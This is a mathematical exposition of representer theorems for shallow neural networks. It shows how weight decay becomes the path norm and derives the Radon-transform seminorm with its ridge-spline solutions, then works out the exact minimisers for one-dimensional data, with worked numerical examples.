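*Featured Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Learning and Neural Networks* notes that a general RKBS may have no predual, and holds that continuous evaluation does not guarantee a feature map. Every RKBS has a feature map under the definition above, so the second claim can be true only under a stricter definition. The trivial feature map, which takes the function space as its own feature space, does not help find the extreme points of the ball. Whether the minimisers are finite networks depends on those extreme points.

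The recent versions also allow vector outputs. Each neuron then has a vector of output weights, and the norm is the sum of the lengths of these vectors. Boyer and colleagues show that the extreme points of the corresponding ball are point masses multiplied by a vector of length 1. Each extreme point is therefore a single neuron connected to all the outputs. With $D$ outputs and $N$ examples there are $ND$ measurements, so the abstract theorem gives a minimiser with at most $ND$ neurons.

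This count gives no bound when each output is a function, as in networks that map one function to another. *Vector-Valued Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* still proves a representer theorem for infinite-dimensional outputs, and applies it to DeepONets, which learn maps between functions, and hypernetworks, which produce the weights of another network. Felipe-Sosa's intended application is a network whose output solves a differential equation for electrical activity in the brain.

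### Many minimisers and no recipe

The theorem concerns the extreme points of the solution set, but a training algorithm may end at a different minimiser. Boyer and colleagues also show that a minimiser on a face of the solution set with finite dimension $j$ is a mixture of at most $N + j$ extreme points of the ball. In the problem with three candidates, points inside the segment have $j = 1$ and use $2 + 1 = 3$ neurons. When the solution set is infinite-dimensional, some minimisers have no bound on their number of neurons. One-dimensional data provide many explicit examples.

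A network with $N$ neurons can reach the same minimum of this objective as an infinitely wide one, so adding more neurons cannot lower it. Extra width may still make the minimum easier to reach, but the proof does not address this. The proof obtains a minimiser from a convergent subsequence and an extreme point, without constructing either.

Boyer and colleagues note that moving from a Hilbert space to a Banach space replaces the linear system with a convex problem that has infinitely many constraints. For networks, the dual problem has one constraint for every possible neuron. Duval recommends greedy methods such as the conditional gradient algorithm, which builds up a solution by adding one extreme point at a time. For a network, each step adds the neuron whose outputs on the training inputs best match the current errors, and finding that neuron is again a non-convex search.

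## Which norm weight decay imposes on a shallow network

The theorem in the previous section also applies to weight decay, because weight decay penalises both layers of weights while the function depends only on their product. This is not obvious, because the theorem penalises the total variation of a measure, which for a finite network is a sum of absolute values. Weight decay is a sum of squares, and a squared penalty on the same integrals led to solutions with a continuum of neurons.

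### From squares to absolute values

Rescaling a neuron $v\,\rho(w^\top x - b)$ by $\gamma > 0$, which leaves the function unchanged, turns its share of the penalty into $\tfrac12(v^2/\gamma^2 + \gamma^2\|w\|^2)$. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, $\tfrac12(p^2 + q^2) \ge pq$ for nonnegative $p$ and $q$, with equality when $p = q$. Hence

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{v^2}{\gamma^2} + \gamma^2 \|w\|^2\right) \ge |v|\,\|w\|,$$

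with equality when $\gamma^2 = |v| / \|w\|$. The right-hand side does not depend on $\gamma$. Each neuron has its own $\gamma$, so the cheapest rescaling of a whole network costs

$$\sum_{k=1}^K |v_k|\,\|w_k\|,$$

which is the path norm. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, give this proof for networks with unpenalised biases. They credit the original argument, for networks without such biases, to Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro.

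For example, take

$$f(x) = 2\rho(3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5) - \rho(x_1).$$

The input weight vectors have lengths 5 and 1, so half the sum of squared weights is $\tfrac12(4 + 25 + 1 + 1) = 15.5$. The second neuron is already balanced. Rescaling the first with $\gamma^2 = \tfrac25$ makes its output weight and the length of its input weight vector both equal to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, which reduces its contribution from 14.5 to 10. The total is now 11, which is the path norm $2\cdot 5 + 1 \cdot 1$.

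The bias shrinks along with the input weights, but this doesn't reduce the penalty, which excludes biases. If weight decay included them, the same argument would give a penalty of $|v|\sqrt{\|w\|^2 + b^2}$ per neuron, and the example's total would be $2\sqrt{50} + 1 \approx 15.1$. A fold far from the origin would then add more to the penalty than the same fold near the origin. Savarese and colleagues warn that penalising the biases would change their results substantially.

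At any minimum of the regularised training loss, even a local one, every neuron satisfies $|v_k| = \|w_k\|$, since otherwise a small rescaling would reduce the penalty without changing the fit. If we then rescale each neuron so that $\|w_k\| = 1$, the path norm becomes $\sum_k |v_k|$, the total variation of the measure that represents the network. Minimising the weight decay penalty is therefore equivalent to minimising a sum of absolute values, so the sparse solutions of the previous section still apply.

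### What a linear function costs

The identity $\rho(x_1) - \rho(-x_1) = x_1$ shows that two neurons with a total path norm of 2 can produce a function with no fold. Whether $x_1$ requires a path norm of 2 depends on the architecture. Some networks have a skip connection, a direct link from the inputs to the output that adds a term $u^\top x + s$. If the penalty does not include $u$, such a network can produce $x_1$ with no hidden neurons and zero penalty.

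The free affine term also makes other pairs of neurons cheaper. Suppose that two neurons share a fold and face opposite ways, and write $t = w^\top x - b$. Since $\rho(-t) = \rho(t) - t$,

$$a\,\rho(t) + c\,\rho(-t) = (a + c)\,\rho(t) - c\,t.$$

As written, the pair adds $|a| + |c|$ to the penalty, but it adds only $|a + c|$ once the skip connection absorbs $-ct$. For $\rho(x_1) - \rho(-x_1)$, the second value is $|1 - 1| = 0$.

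There are thus two penalties on functions, which differ in how they treat affine functions. The variation norm penalises the linear part of a function but not the constant part, because the output bias is not penalised here, while the Radon seminorm penalises neither. Most of the theory uses the Radon seminorm because it has an explicit formula in terms of $f$.

### The formula in one dimension

For functions of one variable, Savarese and colleagues find that the lowest weight decay penalty, over networks of any width and their limits, is

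$$\max\left(\int |f''(x)|\,dx,\;\; |f'(-\infty) + f'(\infty)|\right).$$

Here $f''$ may include point masses, so that a kink contributes the absolute change in slope.

Their proof is easy to shorten. Every neuron of unit input weight is either $\rho(x - b)$, which faces right, or $\rho(b - x)$, which faces left. Let $r(b)$ and $l(b)$ be the amounts of output weight on the two neurons with a kink at $b$. Each kind of neuron has second derivative $\delta(x - b)$, so $f'' = r + l$. The function therefore determines the sum $r + l$, and the only freedom left is in the difference $s = r - l$. Far to the right only the right-facing neurons are active and far to the left only the left-facing ones, so

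$$f'(\infty) + f'(-\infty) = \int r - \int l = \int s.$$

The total variation is $\int (|r| + |l|)$, and for any two numbers $|r| + |l| = \max(|r + l|, |r - l|)$. The total variation is therefore $\int \max(|f''|, |s|)$, which can't be smaller than $\int|f''|$ or $|\int s|$. To reach the larger of the two, make $s$ a multiple of $|f''|$ with the required integral if that multiple is at most 1 in size. If it would exceed 1, take $|s| \ge |f''|$ everywhere, with a constant sign. ∎

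The function $|x|$ has a single kink where the slope changes by 2, and its end slopes, $-1$ and $1$, sum to zero, so its penalty is 2. Adding $5x$ leaves $f''$ unchanged but makes the end slopes 4 and 6, which raises the penalty to 10. The network $6\rho(x) - 4\rho(-x)$ attains this value. If the network includes an unpenalised affine term, adding $5x$ does not change the penalty, and the formula reduces to $\int |f''|$.

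This integral is the total amount by which the slope changes, counting increases and decreases alike. It does not depend on where the slope changes or how abruptly. For example, the integral is 1 both for the curve that equals $x^2/2$ on $[0,1]$ and continues in straight lines outside, and for the single neuron $\rho(x - \tfrac12)$.

### Why several dimensions are harder

In several dimensions, the natural counterpart of $f''$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its trace is the Laplacian $\Delta f$, the sum of the second derivatives along the axes. Savarese and colleagues show that if all output weights are nonnegative, the total variation of the measure is

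$$\lim_{r \to \infty} \frac{1}{\kappa\, r^{d-1}} \int_{\|x\| \le r} \Delta f(x)\,dx,$$

where $\kappa$ is the volume of the unit ball in $d - 1$ dimensions. The division by $r^{d-1}$ is necessary because a neuron's fold runs across the whole ball, and its area grows at that rate.

It would be natural to handle mixed signs by replacing the trace with the sum of the absolute values of the Hessian's eigenvalues. But Savarese and colleagues refute this with the function

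$$h(x) = \int_{\|w\| = 1} \left[\rho(w^\top x + 1) - 2\rho(w^\top x) + \rho(w^\top x - 1)\right] dw.$$

This is a round bump that fades away from the origin. The normalised integral is zero for $h$ for any norm of the Hessian, yet the measure has total variation 4 times the area of the unit sphere. One could fit any finite data set with such bumps, apparently with no penalty.

The guess fails because the Hessian at $x$ adds up all the neurons whose folds pass through $x$. Far from the origin, positive and negative folds from many directions overlap and nearly cancel, so computing the norm requires separating them.

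### The Radon transform and the ramp filter

The Radon transform of $f$ lists its integrals over all hyperplanes:

$$\mathcal{R}f(w, b) = \int_{w^\top x = b} f(x)\,dx, \qquad \|w\| = 1.$$

In the plane, the hyperplanes are lines. A CT scanner measures the integral of a body's density along many lines and computes an image by inverting the transform. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues use the same mathematics in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) to recover the weights of an infinitely wide network from the function it computes.

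Suppose the network has a smooth density $\alpha(w, b)$ of output weight. The Laplacian turns the neuron $\rho(w^\top x - b)$ into $\delta(w^\top x - b)$, which is zero except on the fold. Differentiating under the integral therefore gives

$$\Delta f(x) = \int_{\|w\|=1} \alpha(w, w^\top x)\,dw.$$

The right-hand side adds up $\alpha$ over all the hyperplanes through $x$. This operation is called back-projection, and there is a classical formula for undoing it. One takes the Radon transform of $\Delta f$ and applies a ramp filter $\Lambda^{d-1}$, which multiplies the component of frequency $\omega$ in the variable $b$ by $|\omega|^{d-1}$:

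$$\alpha = \gamma_d\, \Lambda^{d-1} \mathcal{R}\,\Delta f, \qquad \gamma_d = \frac{1}{2(2\pi)^{d-1}}.$$

For a fixed direction $w$, the Radon transform of a function contains exactly the function's frequencies on the line through the origin along $w$. These lines all meet at the origin, so they are denser at low frequencies, and adding them up without a filter would give low frequencies too much weight. The filter's factor $|\omega|^{d-1}$ corrects for this. In the plane it is $|\omega|$, whose graph looks like a ramp.

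The Radon transform turns the Laplacian into a second derivative in $b$. The seminorm is therefore

$$\|f\|_{\mathcal R} = \gamma_d \int\!\!\int \left|\partial_b^2 \Lambda^{d-1} \mathcal{R} f(w, b)\right| dw\,db.$$

In odd dimensions, the ramp filter takes $d - 1$ more derivatives, up to a sign, so the integrand is $|\partial_b^{d+1}\mathcal{R}f|$. For $d = 1$, the "sphere" consists of the two directions $\pm1$, the hyperplanes are points, and the formula gives $\int|f''|$ again.

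The inversion formula assumes that $\alpha$ is even, meaning that $\alpha(w, b) = \alpha(-w, -b)$, where $(w, b)$ and $(-w, -b)$ describe the same hyperplane. The odd part of a measure contributes only a linear function, by the identity $\rho(t) - \rho(-t) = t$, so a free affine term can replace it. Ongie and colleagues prove that each function of finite cost then has exactly one even measure that represents it.

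### Why a neuron becomes a point mass

In the plane, applying the formula's Laplacian to a single neuron $\rho(w_0^\top x - b_0)$ leaves only its fold, which is a line. A line that crosses the fold at an angle $\theta$ meets it once, and the integral along it is $1/|\sin\theta|$ regardless of its offset $b$. For such a direction, the Radon transform is constant in $b$, and the ramp filter removes constants because it multiplies frequency zero by zero. This leaves only the lines parallel to the fold, and all of them miss it except the fold itself. The result is a point mass split equally between $(w_0, b_0)$ and $(-w_0, -b_0)$.

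This picture is informal, since $1/|\sin\theta|$ blows up as the lines become parallel. There is also a more basic difficulty. A neuron grows without bound, so its integrals over hyperplanes are infinite, and its second derivative is not an ordinary function. Ongie and colleagues avoid both problems by moving all the operations onto a smooth test function:

$$\|f\|_{\mathcal R} = \sup_\psi \; -\gamma_d \int f(x)\, (-\Delta)^{(d+1)/2}\mathcal{R}^*\psi(x)\,dx.$$

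Here $\mathcal{R}^*$ is back-projection, and $\psi$ ranges over smooth, rapidly decaying, even functions of $(w, b)$ with values between $-1$ and $1$. For a network whose neurons have unit input weights and output weights $v_k$, the expression after the supremum equals $\sum_k v_k\,\psi(w_k, b_k)$. If no two neurons share a hyperplane, one can choose $\psi$ to match the sign of every $v_k$, so the seminorm is $\sum_k|v_k|$. The two neurons in $\rho(x_1) - \rho(-x_1)$ do share a hyperplane, and because $\psi$ is even, it takes the same value at both and the sum is always zero.

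In the two-neuron example, the formula gives a mass of $10$ at direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and offset $1$, and a mass of $-1$ at direction $(1, 0)$ and offset $0$. The seminorm is $11$, so no other shallow network computes this function with a smaller norm, whatever its width and with or without a skip connection.

Parhi and Nowak state the same rule for finite networks but require only that the pairs $(w_k, b_k)$ be distinct. The pairs $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ are distinct, so their lemma would give a seminorm of 2 for the function $x_1$. The stricter condition of Ongie and colleagues is correct. The error does not affect the training problem, because merging two neurons on the same hyperplane never raises the path norm.

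### Properties of the seminorm

Ongie and colleagues show that $\|f\|_{\mathcal R}$ is zero only for affine functions, and that shifting or rotating $f$ does not change it. Shrinking a function horizontally by a factor $\varepsilon$, to $f(x/\varepsilon)$, multiplies its seminorm by $1/\varepsilon$, so a bump of height 1 has a larger seminorm when it is narrower. If narrower bumps had smaller seminorms, the best way to fit data would be to put a thin spike on each example and predict zero elsewhere. Ongie and colleagues note that a penalty with derivatives of order lower than $d + 1$ would have this defect.

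The seminorm does not come from an inner product, so no kernel method minimises it. Any seminorm that comes from an inner product satisfies the parallelogram law $\|f+g\|^2 + \|f-g\|^2 = 2\|f\|^2 + 2\|g\|^2$. Two neurons $f$ and $g$ with different folds, each with seminorm 1, violate this law. Their sum and their difference both have seminorm 2, so the left side is 8 and the right side is 4.

Without the free linear term, there is no equally clean formula. Let $g$ be the average gradient of $f$ over a very large sphere. Ongie and colleagues prove that the cost lies between $\max(\|f\|_{\mathcal R}, 2\|g\|)$ and $\|f\|_{\mathcal R} + 2\|g\|$. In one dimension it always equals the lower bound, which is the formula of Savarese and colleagues. In two dimensions the function $|x_1| + x_2$ attains the upper bound, with a cost of 4 where the lower bound is 2. In one dimension, reversing the direction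 of some neurons adds a linear term without extra cost. But reversing the neurons that make up $|x_1|$ can only add a linear term in $x_1$, so the slope in $x_2$ needs its own neurons.

The two costs are finite for the same functions, though, so networks with and without a skip connection have the same native space.

### The theorem of Parhi and Nowak

The formulas so far give the price of a known function. Parhi and Nowak turn to fitting data, and they treat a whole family of penalties at once. For an integer $m \ge 2$, define

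$$\mathrm{R}_m = \gamma_d\, \partial_b^m \Lambda^{d-1}\mathcal{R}, \qquad \rho_m(t) = \frac{\max(0, t)^{m-1}}{(m-1)!}.$$

The activation $\rho_2$ is the ReLU, $\rho_3$ is half its square, and $\rho_4$ is a sixth of its cube. The operator $\mathrm{R}_m$ turns a neuron with activation $\rho_m$ into a point mass split equally between the neuron's parameter pair and the opposite pair. If $m$ is odd, the half at the opposite pair has its sign reversed. The penalty is the total variation $\|\mathrm{R}_m f\|$, which for $m = 2$ is the Radon seminorm.

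The native space $\mathcal{F}_m$ contains the functions that grow no faster than a polynomial of degree $m - 1$ and for which $\mathrm{R}_m f$ is a finite measure. With this growth limit, the functions with zero penalty are exactly the polynomials of degree less than $m$, which form a space $\mathcal{N}_m$ of dimension $\binom{d + m - 1}{d}$. Without the limit, the Laplacian alone would send infinitely many independent functions to zero, such as $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ and $e^{x_1}\sin x_2$.

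**Theorem.** Let $G: \mathbb{R}^N \to \mathbb{R}$ be strictly convex, coercive and lower semicontinuous. Let $V: \mathcal{F}_m \to \mathbb{R}^N$ be linear, continuous and onto, and suppose that no two different polynomials in $\mathcal{N}_m$ have the same measurements under $V$. Then the problem

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_m} \; G(Vf) + \|\mathrm{R}_m f\|$$

has a solution of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^K v_k\,\rho_m(w_k^\top x - b_k) + c(x), \qquad K \le N - \dim \mathcal{N}_m,$$

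where $\|w_k\| = 1$ and $c$ is a polynomial of degree less than $m$.

In data fitting, $Vf$ is the list of values $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_N)$, and $G$ is the training loss divided by $\lambda$. For ReLU networks, $c$ is an affine function, which a skip connection can implement. The space of affine functions has dimension $d + 1$, which gives the familiar bound of $N - d - 1$ neurons, or 89 for 100 examples in 10 dimensions. The condition on $V$ then means that the inputs don't all lie in one hyperplane.

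The proof first uses strict convexity to show that all minimisers make the same predictions, which reduces the problem to exact fitting. The polynomial $c$ then matches $\dim\mathcal{N}_m$ of the measurements, and the extreme-point argument from the previous section shows that the remaining measurements need at most one neuron each.

Coercivity is necessary because the free polynomial is not penalised. The logistic loss, a standard choice for labels $\pm1$, is strictly convex but not coercive, because it tends to zero as a correct prediction becomes more confident. If a hyperplane separates the two classes, multiplying the corresponding affine function by larger and larger constants brings the loss ever closer to zero while the penalty stays at zero. The loss never reaches zero, so there is no minimiser.

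Parhi and Nowak also make $\mathcal{F}_m$ a Banach space. Since $\|\mathrm{R}_m f\|$ cannot detect the polynomial part of a function, they add a second term that measures it:

$$\|f\|_{\mathcal{F}_m} = \|\mathrm{R}_m f\| + \|\phi(f)\|_2.$$

The vector $\phi(f)$ consists of $\dim \mathcal{N}_m$ linear measurements of $f$ that together uniquely determine any polynomial in $\mathcal{N}_m$. For ReLU networks in one variable, one choice is $\phi(f) = (f(0),\, f(1) - f(0))$, since the intercept and slope determine a line. Evaluation at a point is continuous in this norm, so $\mathcal{F}_m$ is a reproducing kernel Banach space.

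The solutions are called ridge splines. A classical spline of order $m$ is a function whose $m$-th derivative is a sum of point masses at its knots. A ridge spline is defined the same way, with $\mathrm{R}_m$ in place of the derivative, and its knots are the neurons' parameters $(w_k, b_k)$. In one dimension the two definitions coincide, so training a wide enough network with the matching regulariser amounts to fitting a spline. In higher dimensions ridge splines are still piecewise polynomial, unlike polyharmonic splines, the usual multivariate generalisation.

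### Keeping the biases from escaping

The previous section showed that a minimiser may not exist when biases are unbounded. Parhi and Nowak point out that earlier work on such problems assumed a compact domain, and that some of it simply assumed a minimiser exists.

Free affine functions solve the problem, and one variable is enough to see how. From each neuron $\rho(x - b)$, subtract the line that agrees with it at $0$ and $1$:

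$$g(x, b) = \rho(x - b) - (1 - x)\,\rho(-b) - x\,\rho(1 - b).$$

If $b$ lies to the left of $0$, $1$ and $x$, the neuron is a straight line across these points, so the subtraction leaves zero. If $b$ lies to the right of all three, every term is zero. So for each fixed $x$, the corrected neuron $g(x, b)$ is a continuous function of $b$ that vanishes outside a bounded interval. This makes it an admissible test function for weak-star convergence, so the predictions converge along with the measures and the existence proof works. The subtracted lines have no penalty, and the affine term can restore them.

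Unser (2022), in *Ridges, Neural Networks, and the Radon Transform*, does this in any dimension, using smooth averages instead of the values at $0$ and $1$. Parhi and Nowak had used a correction of the same form but showed only that it makes the corrected neuron bounded and continuous in $(w, b)$. Boundedness makes $V$ continuous in norm, as their theorem requires, but the existence of a minimiser needs weak-star continuity, which is stronger. Point evaluations have both properties, so the theorem holds for data fitting. For arbitrary measurements, the theorem needs "weak-star continuous" where it says "continuous".

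Unser also finds a flaw in how Parhi and Nowak derive three of their lemmas. They work with Lizorkin distributions, a class of generalised functions in which adding a polynomial makes no difference. In that class, $\rho(x - b)$, $\tfrac12|x - b|$ and $x + \rho(x - b)$ are the same object, so reasoning about that object alone cannot determine which of the three a network should use. Unser still judges the main results to be qualitatively correct, and he describes how to repair the proofs. He also characterises the full solution set for ReLU networks. Every extreme point of this set is a finite network plus an affine function, and the other solutions are mixtures of these extreme points or limits of such mixtures.

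For point evaluations, a more elementary argument shows that distant biases are useless. If a neuron's fold does not pass between the training inputs, the neuron is affine on all of them, or zero. Replacing it with an affine function keeps the fit and removes its entire penalty. A minimiser can therefore use only folds that separate some inputs from others. With unit input weights, this implies $|b_k| \le \max_i \|x_i\|$, so the remaining neurons form a compact set. Parhi and Nowak prove the same bound by looking at the solution one direction at a time.

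The shrinking factor $\beta$ from the previous section also limits distant biases, but it makes the penalty on a neuron with output weight $v$ equal to $|v|/\beta(b)$, which favours folds near the origin. Unser points out that this gives up a useful invariance. Under the Radon seminorm, shifting or rotating all the inputs leaves the problem unchanged, and changing their units is equivalent to changing $\lambda$. With the factor $\beta$, the solution depends on the choice of origin.

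### Back to ordinary training

Since some minimiser is a network of at most $N - \dim\mathcal{N}_m$ neurons, one can search among networks of that width instead of all functions in $\mathcal{F}_m$. For any $K \ge N - \dim\mathcal{N}_m$, Parhi and Nowak show that the problem over functions is equivalent to

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^N \ell(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^K |v_k|\,\|w_k\|^{m-1},$$

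and that one can replace the last sum with $\tfrac12\sum_k (v_k^2 + \|w_k\|^{2m-2})$. The proof is the rescaling argument again, adjusted for the fact that multiplying the input of $\rho_m$ by $\gamma$ multiplies its output by $\gamma^{m-1}$. For $m = 2$, the two penalties are the path norm and weight decay. So a global minimum of ordinary training with weight decay, with a skip connection and enough neurons, solves the problem over the whole function space. (The same paper uses this to bound errors on new data.)

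With other activations, ordinary weight decay imposes a different penalty. For the squared ReLU, $\rho_3$, rescaling a neuron's weights leaves $p = |v|\,\|w\|^2$ unchanged. Minimising $\tfrac12(v^2 + \|w\|^2)$ over all rescalings gives about $0.94\,p^{2/3}$, whereas the penalty in the theorem is $p$. A sum of such powers is neither a norm nor convex. It penalises one neuron with $p = 2$ less than two neurons with $p = 1$ (1.5 against 1.9). To get the theorem's penalty, one would have to use $\tfrac12(v^2 + \|w\|^4)$. Parhi and Nowak suggest that practitioners using activations other than the ReLU consider regularisers adapted in this way.

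### Other activations

One can also choose the penalty first and derive the activation from it. Unser (2022), in *From Kernel Methods to Neural Networks*, replaces the Laplacian with a more general operator $\mathrm{L}$, which multiplies the component of $f$ at frequency $\xi$ by a number $\hat L(\|\xi\|)$. The penalty is the total variation of $\Lambda^{d-1}\mathcal{R}\,\mathrm{L}f$, up to a constant, and the solutions are shallow networks whose activation is the inverse Fourier transform of $1/\hat L$ in one variable.

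For $\hat L(\omega) = \omega^2$, the activation is $-\tfrac12|t|$, which is the ReLU up to sign and an added linear function. For $\hat L(\omega) = |\omega|^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, it is a multiple of $|t|^{\alpha - 1}$, with an extra factor $\log|t|$ when $\alpha$ is odd. For $\hat L(\omega) = 1 + \omega^2$, it is the bump $\tfrac12 e^{-|t|}$.

The behaviour of $\hat L$ at frequency zero determines which polynomials are unpenalised. The last example has no polynomial term because $1 + \omega^2$ is never zero. For the Laplacian, $\hat L$ has a zero of order 2 there, so affine functions are unpenalised. Sigmoid activations need a separate extension of the framework in which only constants are unpenalised, so the network needs an output bias but no skip connection. Unser also shows that the polynomial term lets these networks approximate functions without the usual restriction to a bounded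 set of inputs.

If we replace total variation with a squared norm and keep the same operator, the solution is a sum of radial functions centred on the data points, as in a kernel method.

### Functions with infinite norm

Every function with finite norm is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded. This rules out functions with jumps, and $x^2$ on the whole line. But some Lipschitz functions have infinite norm, such as $\sin x$, whose slope is bounded but keeps changing forever, and the integral of its absolute second derivative, $\int|\sin x|\,dx$, is infinite.

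In several dimensions, smoothness matters as well. Ongie and colleagues prove that in odd dimensions a function has finite seminorm if it and all its derivatives up to order $d + 1$ are absolutely integrable. The number of derivatives grows with the dimension, and some functions do need to be smoother in higher dimensions to have finite seminorm. One example is the bump equal to $(1 - \|x\|^2)^k$ inside the unit ball and zero outside. In odd dimensions from 3 upwards, its seminorm is finite exactly when $k \ge (d+1)/2$. With $k = 2$, the seminorm is about 46.3 in three dimensions and infinite in five. An infinitely smooth bump, such as $\exp(-1/(1 - \|x\|^2))$ inside the ball and zero outside, has finite seminorm in every odd dimension.

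Some piecewise linear functions have infinite seminorm, which is surprising because a ReLU network is itself piecewise linear. Ongie and colleagues prove this for the pyramid $\rho(1 - |x_1| - |x_2|)$, which has height 1 at the origin and is zero outside a square. Shallow networks can approximate it more and more closely, but only if their weights grow without bound.

The formula for the plane indicates why the pyramid's norm is infinite. The pyramid's Laplacian is concentrated on its creases, which are line segments. As a line sweeps across a segment at a fixed angle, the integral of the Laplacian along the line jumps when the line reaches the segment's end. The ramp filter turns each jump into a spike proportional to $1/b$, where $b$ is the line's offset from the jump, and the area under $|1/b|$ near zero is infinite. A neuron's crease has no ends, so it causes no jumps. Several creases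 meet at each outer corner of the pyramid, but their spikes do not cancel.

The pyramid is typical. Ongie and colleagues showed that, in two or more dimensions, a continuous piecewise linear function that vanishes outside a bounded region has infinite seminorm if one of its creases is not parallel to any other. They conjectured that finite shallow networks are the only continuous piecewise linear functions with finite seminorm.

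A network with two hidden layers can represent the pyramid with small weights. Four neurons in the first layer compute $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$, and a single neuron in the second computes $\rho(1 - |x_1| - |x_2|)$. Earlier comparisons of shallow and deep networks counted neurons, and by that measure a shallow network can make up for its lack of depth with extra width, but no amount of width is enough when the norm of the weights must stay bounded.

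## Minimisers written out exactly for one-dimensional data

With one input variable and a free affine term, the penalty on a network is $\int |f''(x)|\,dx$, the total amount by which the slope of $f$ changes. This penalty is simple enough that we can write down every minimiser for a given data set and count its neurons. The representer theorem guarantees a minimiser with at most $N - 2$ neurons.

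### Four points and many solutions

Take the data points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,3)$. A function through all four has average slope 0 between the inputs 0 and 1, and average slope 2 between the inputs 2 and 3. Its slope must therefore change by at least 2 in total. Very different functions achieve exactly 2:

- the single neuron $2\rho(x - 1.5)$
- the two-neuron network $\rho(x-1) + \rho(x-2)$, which joins the points with straight lines
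- the infinitely wide network $\int_1^2 2\rho(x-b)\,db$, which follows the parabola $(x-1)^2$ between 1 and 2 and is straight elsewhere

At $x = 1.5$ the three minimisers predict 0, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively. The bound of $N - 2$ neurons is 2 here, so the single-neuron solution uses fewer neurons than the bound and the parabola needs more. Both finite networks are extreme points of the solution set, so considering only extreme points would not single out one solution.

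The slope of any minimiser changes by only 2 in total, so it must rise from 0 to 2 without ever decreasing or leaving that range. Between the inputs 0 and 1, the slope averages 0 and never drops below 0, so it equals 0 throughout. Similarly, it equals 2 between the inputs 2 and 3. All minimisers are therefore equal outside the interval $[1,2]$. Inside it, a minimiser can be any convex curve that joins the two outer lines without a concave kink at either end. These curves fill the triangle with corners $(1,0)$, $(1.5,0)$ and $(2,1)$.

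### Where the data fix the function

Let the inputs be ordered so that $x_1 < \dots < x_N$. Let $s_i$ be the slope of the line from the $i$-th data point to the next, and let $a_i = s_i - s_{i-1}$ be the change of slope at an interior point. The connect-the-dots function follows these lines between the data points and extends the first and last lines to infinity.

**Theorem.** Let $N \ge 4$. A function $f$ through the data minimises $\int|f''|$ exactly when

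- it agrees with the connect-the-dots function to the left of $x_2$ and to the right of $x_{N-1}$;
- it is straight on $[x_i, x_{i+1}]$ whenever $a_i$ and $a_{i+1}$ have opposite signs or one of them is zero;
- it is convex on $[x_{i-1}, x_{i+2}]$ whenever $a_i$ and $a_{i+1}$ are both positive, and concave there whenever both are negative.

*Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* (Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues, 2020) proves this for all functions of finite penalty. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) gives an equivalent description for finite networks.

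**Proof.** Let $\eta$ be the continuous function that equals the sign of $a_i$ at each interior data point $x_i$, equals 0 outside $(x_1, x_N)$, and is linear between neighbouring data points. Its second derivative consists of point masses at the data points, so integrating by parts twice turns $\int \eta f''$ into a weighted sum of $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_N)$. This sum is the same for every $f$ that fits the data. For the connect-the-dots function, $f''$ has mass $a_i$ at $x_i$, so the sum equals $\sum_i |a_i|$.

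Since $|\eta| \le 1$, every function that fits the data satisfies $\int |f''| \ge \int \eta f'' = \sum_i |a_i|$. Equality holds exactly when $f''$ is positive only where $\eta = 1$ and negative only where $\eta = -1$. Between two neighbouring points whose signs differ, $\eta$ lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$, so $f$ can't bend there. Between two points with positive slope changes, $\eta$ equals 1 throughout, and $f$ may bend upwards anywhere. ∎

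Debarre and colleagues call $\eta$ a dual certificate. For the four points, it rises from 0 to 1 on $[0,1]$, stays at 1 on $[1,2]$ and falls back to 0 on $[2,3]$. This gives $\int\eta f'' = f(0) - f(1) - f(2) + f(3) = 2$.

The convexity condition must also hold outside the gap where the function is free. A piecewise linear function that dips to $-1$ at $x = 1.5$ is convex on $[1,2]$, but it must have concave kinks at 1 and 2 to fit the other points, and its slope changes by 10 in total.

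The minimiser is therefore unique exactly when no two neighbouring interior points have slope changes of the same sign. Zigzag data have a unique minimiser, as do any three points. Data on a strictly convex curve do not determine the minimiser in any gap except the first and the last. If there is more than one minimiser, there are uncountably many.

Allowing some training error does not remove this freedom. If the loss is strictly convex, all minimisers make the same predictions at the data points, and Debarre and colleagues find these predictions by solving a finite convex problem. The theorem then applies with the predictions in place of the labels. For the four points, with half the squared error as the loss and $\lambda = \tfrac14$, the predictions are $-\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac54, \tfrac{11}{4}$. The slope between neighbouring predictions increases by $\tfrac12$ at each of the two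 interior points, so the function can still vary between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. The solution first becomes unique at $\lambda = \tfrac12$, where it is the least-squares line $x - \tfrac12$.

For some purposes it does not matter which minimiser training finds. Hanin shows that no minimiser is steeper anywhere than the steepest line joining neighbouring data points. Suppose the labels come, without noise, from a function whose slope is at most $L$ in absolute value, and the inputs are $1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$. Then every minimiser stays within $2L/N$ of that function on $[0,1]$, and no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

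### The fewest neurons that fit the data

Two neighbouring kinks of the same sign, with sizes $a_i$ and $a_{i+1}$, can merge into a single kink of size $a_i + a_{i+1}$ at the weighted average of their positions. This changes the function only between the two original kinks and leaves the penalty unchanged. In the four-point example, it turns the two-neuron network into the single neuron.

A run is a longest possible stretch of consecutive interior points whose slope changes have the same nonzero sign. Debarre and colleagues prove that the sparsest minimiser uses $\lceil r/2 \rceil$ neurons for each run of $r$ points. Their algorithm constructs such a minimiser in a number of steps proportional to $N$. For 100 points on a strictly convex curve, the sparsest minimiser has 49 neurons, half the bound of 98, but if the 100 points zigzag, it needs all 98.

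No other piecewise linear fit, whatever its penalty, has fewer kinks. Boursier and Flammarion (2023) explain why in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*. If the slope increases at the middle of three consecutive points, any fit needs an upward kink strictly between the outer two. A run of $r$ points contains $\lceil r/2 \rceil$ such triples whose open intervals do not overlap, each of which needs its own kink.

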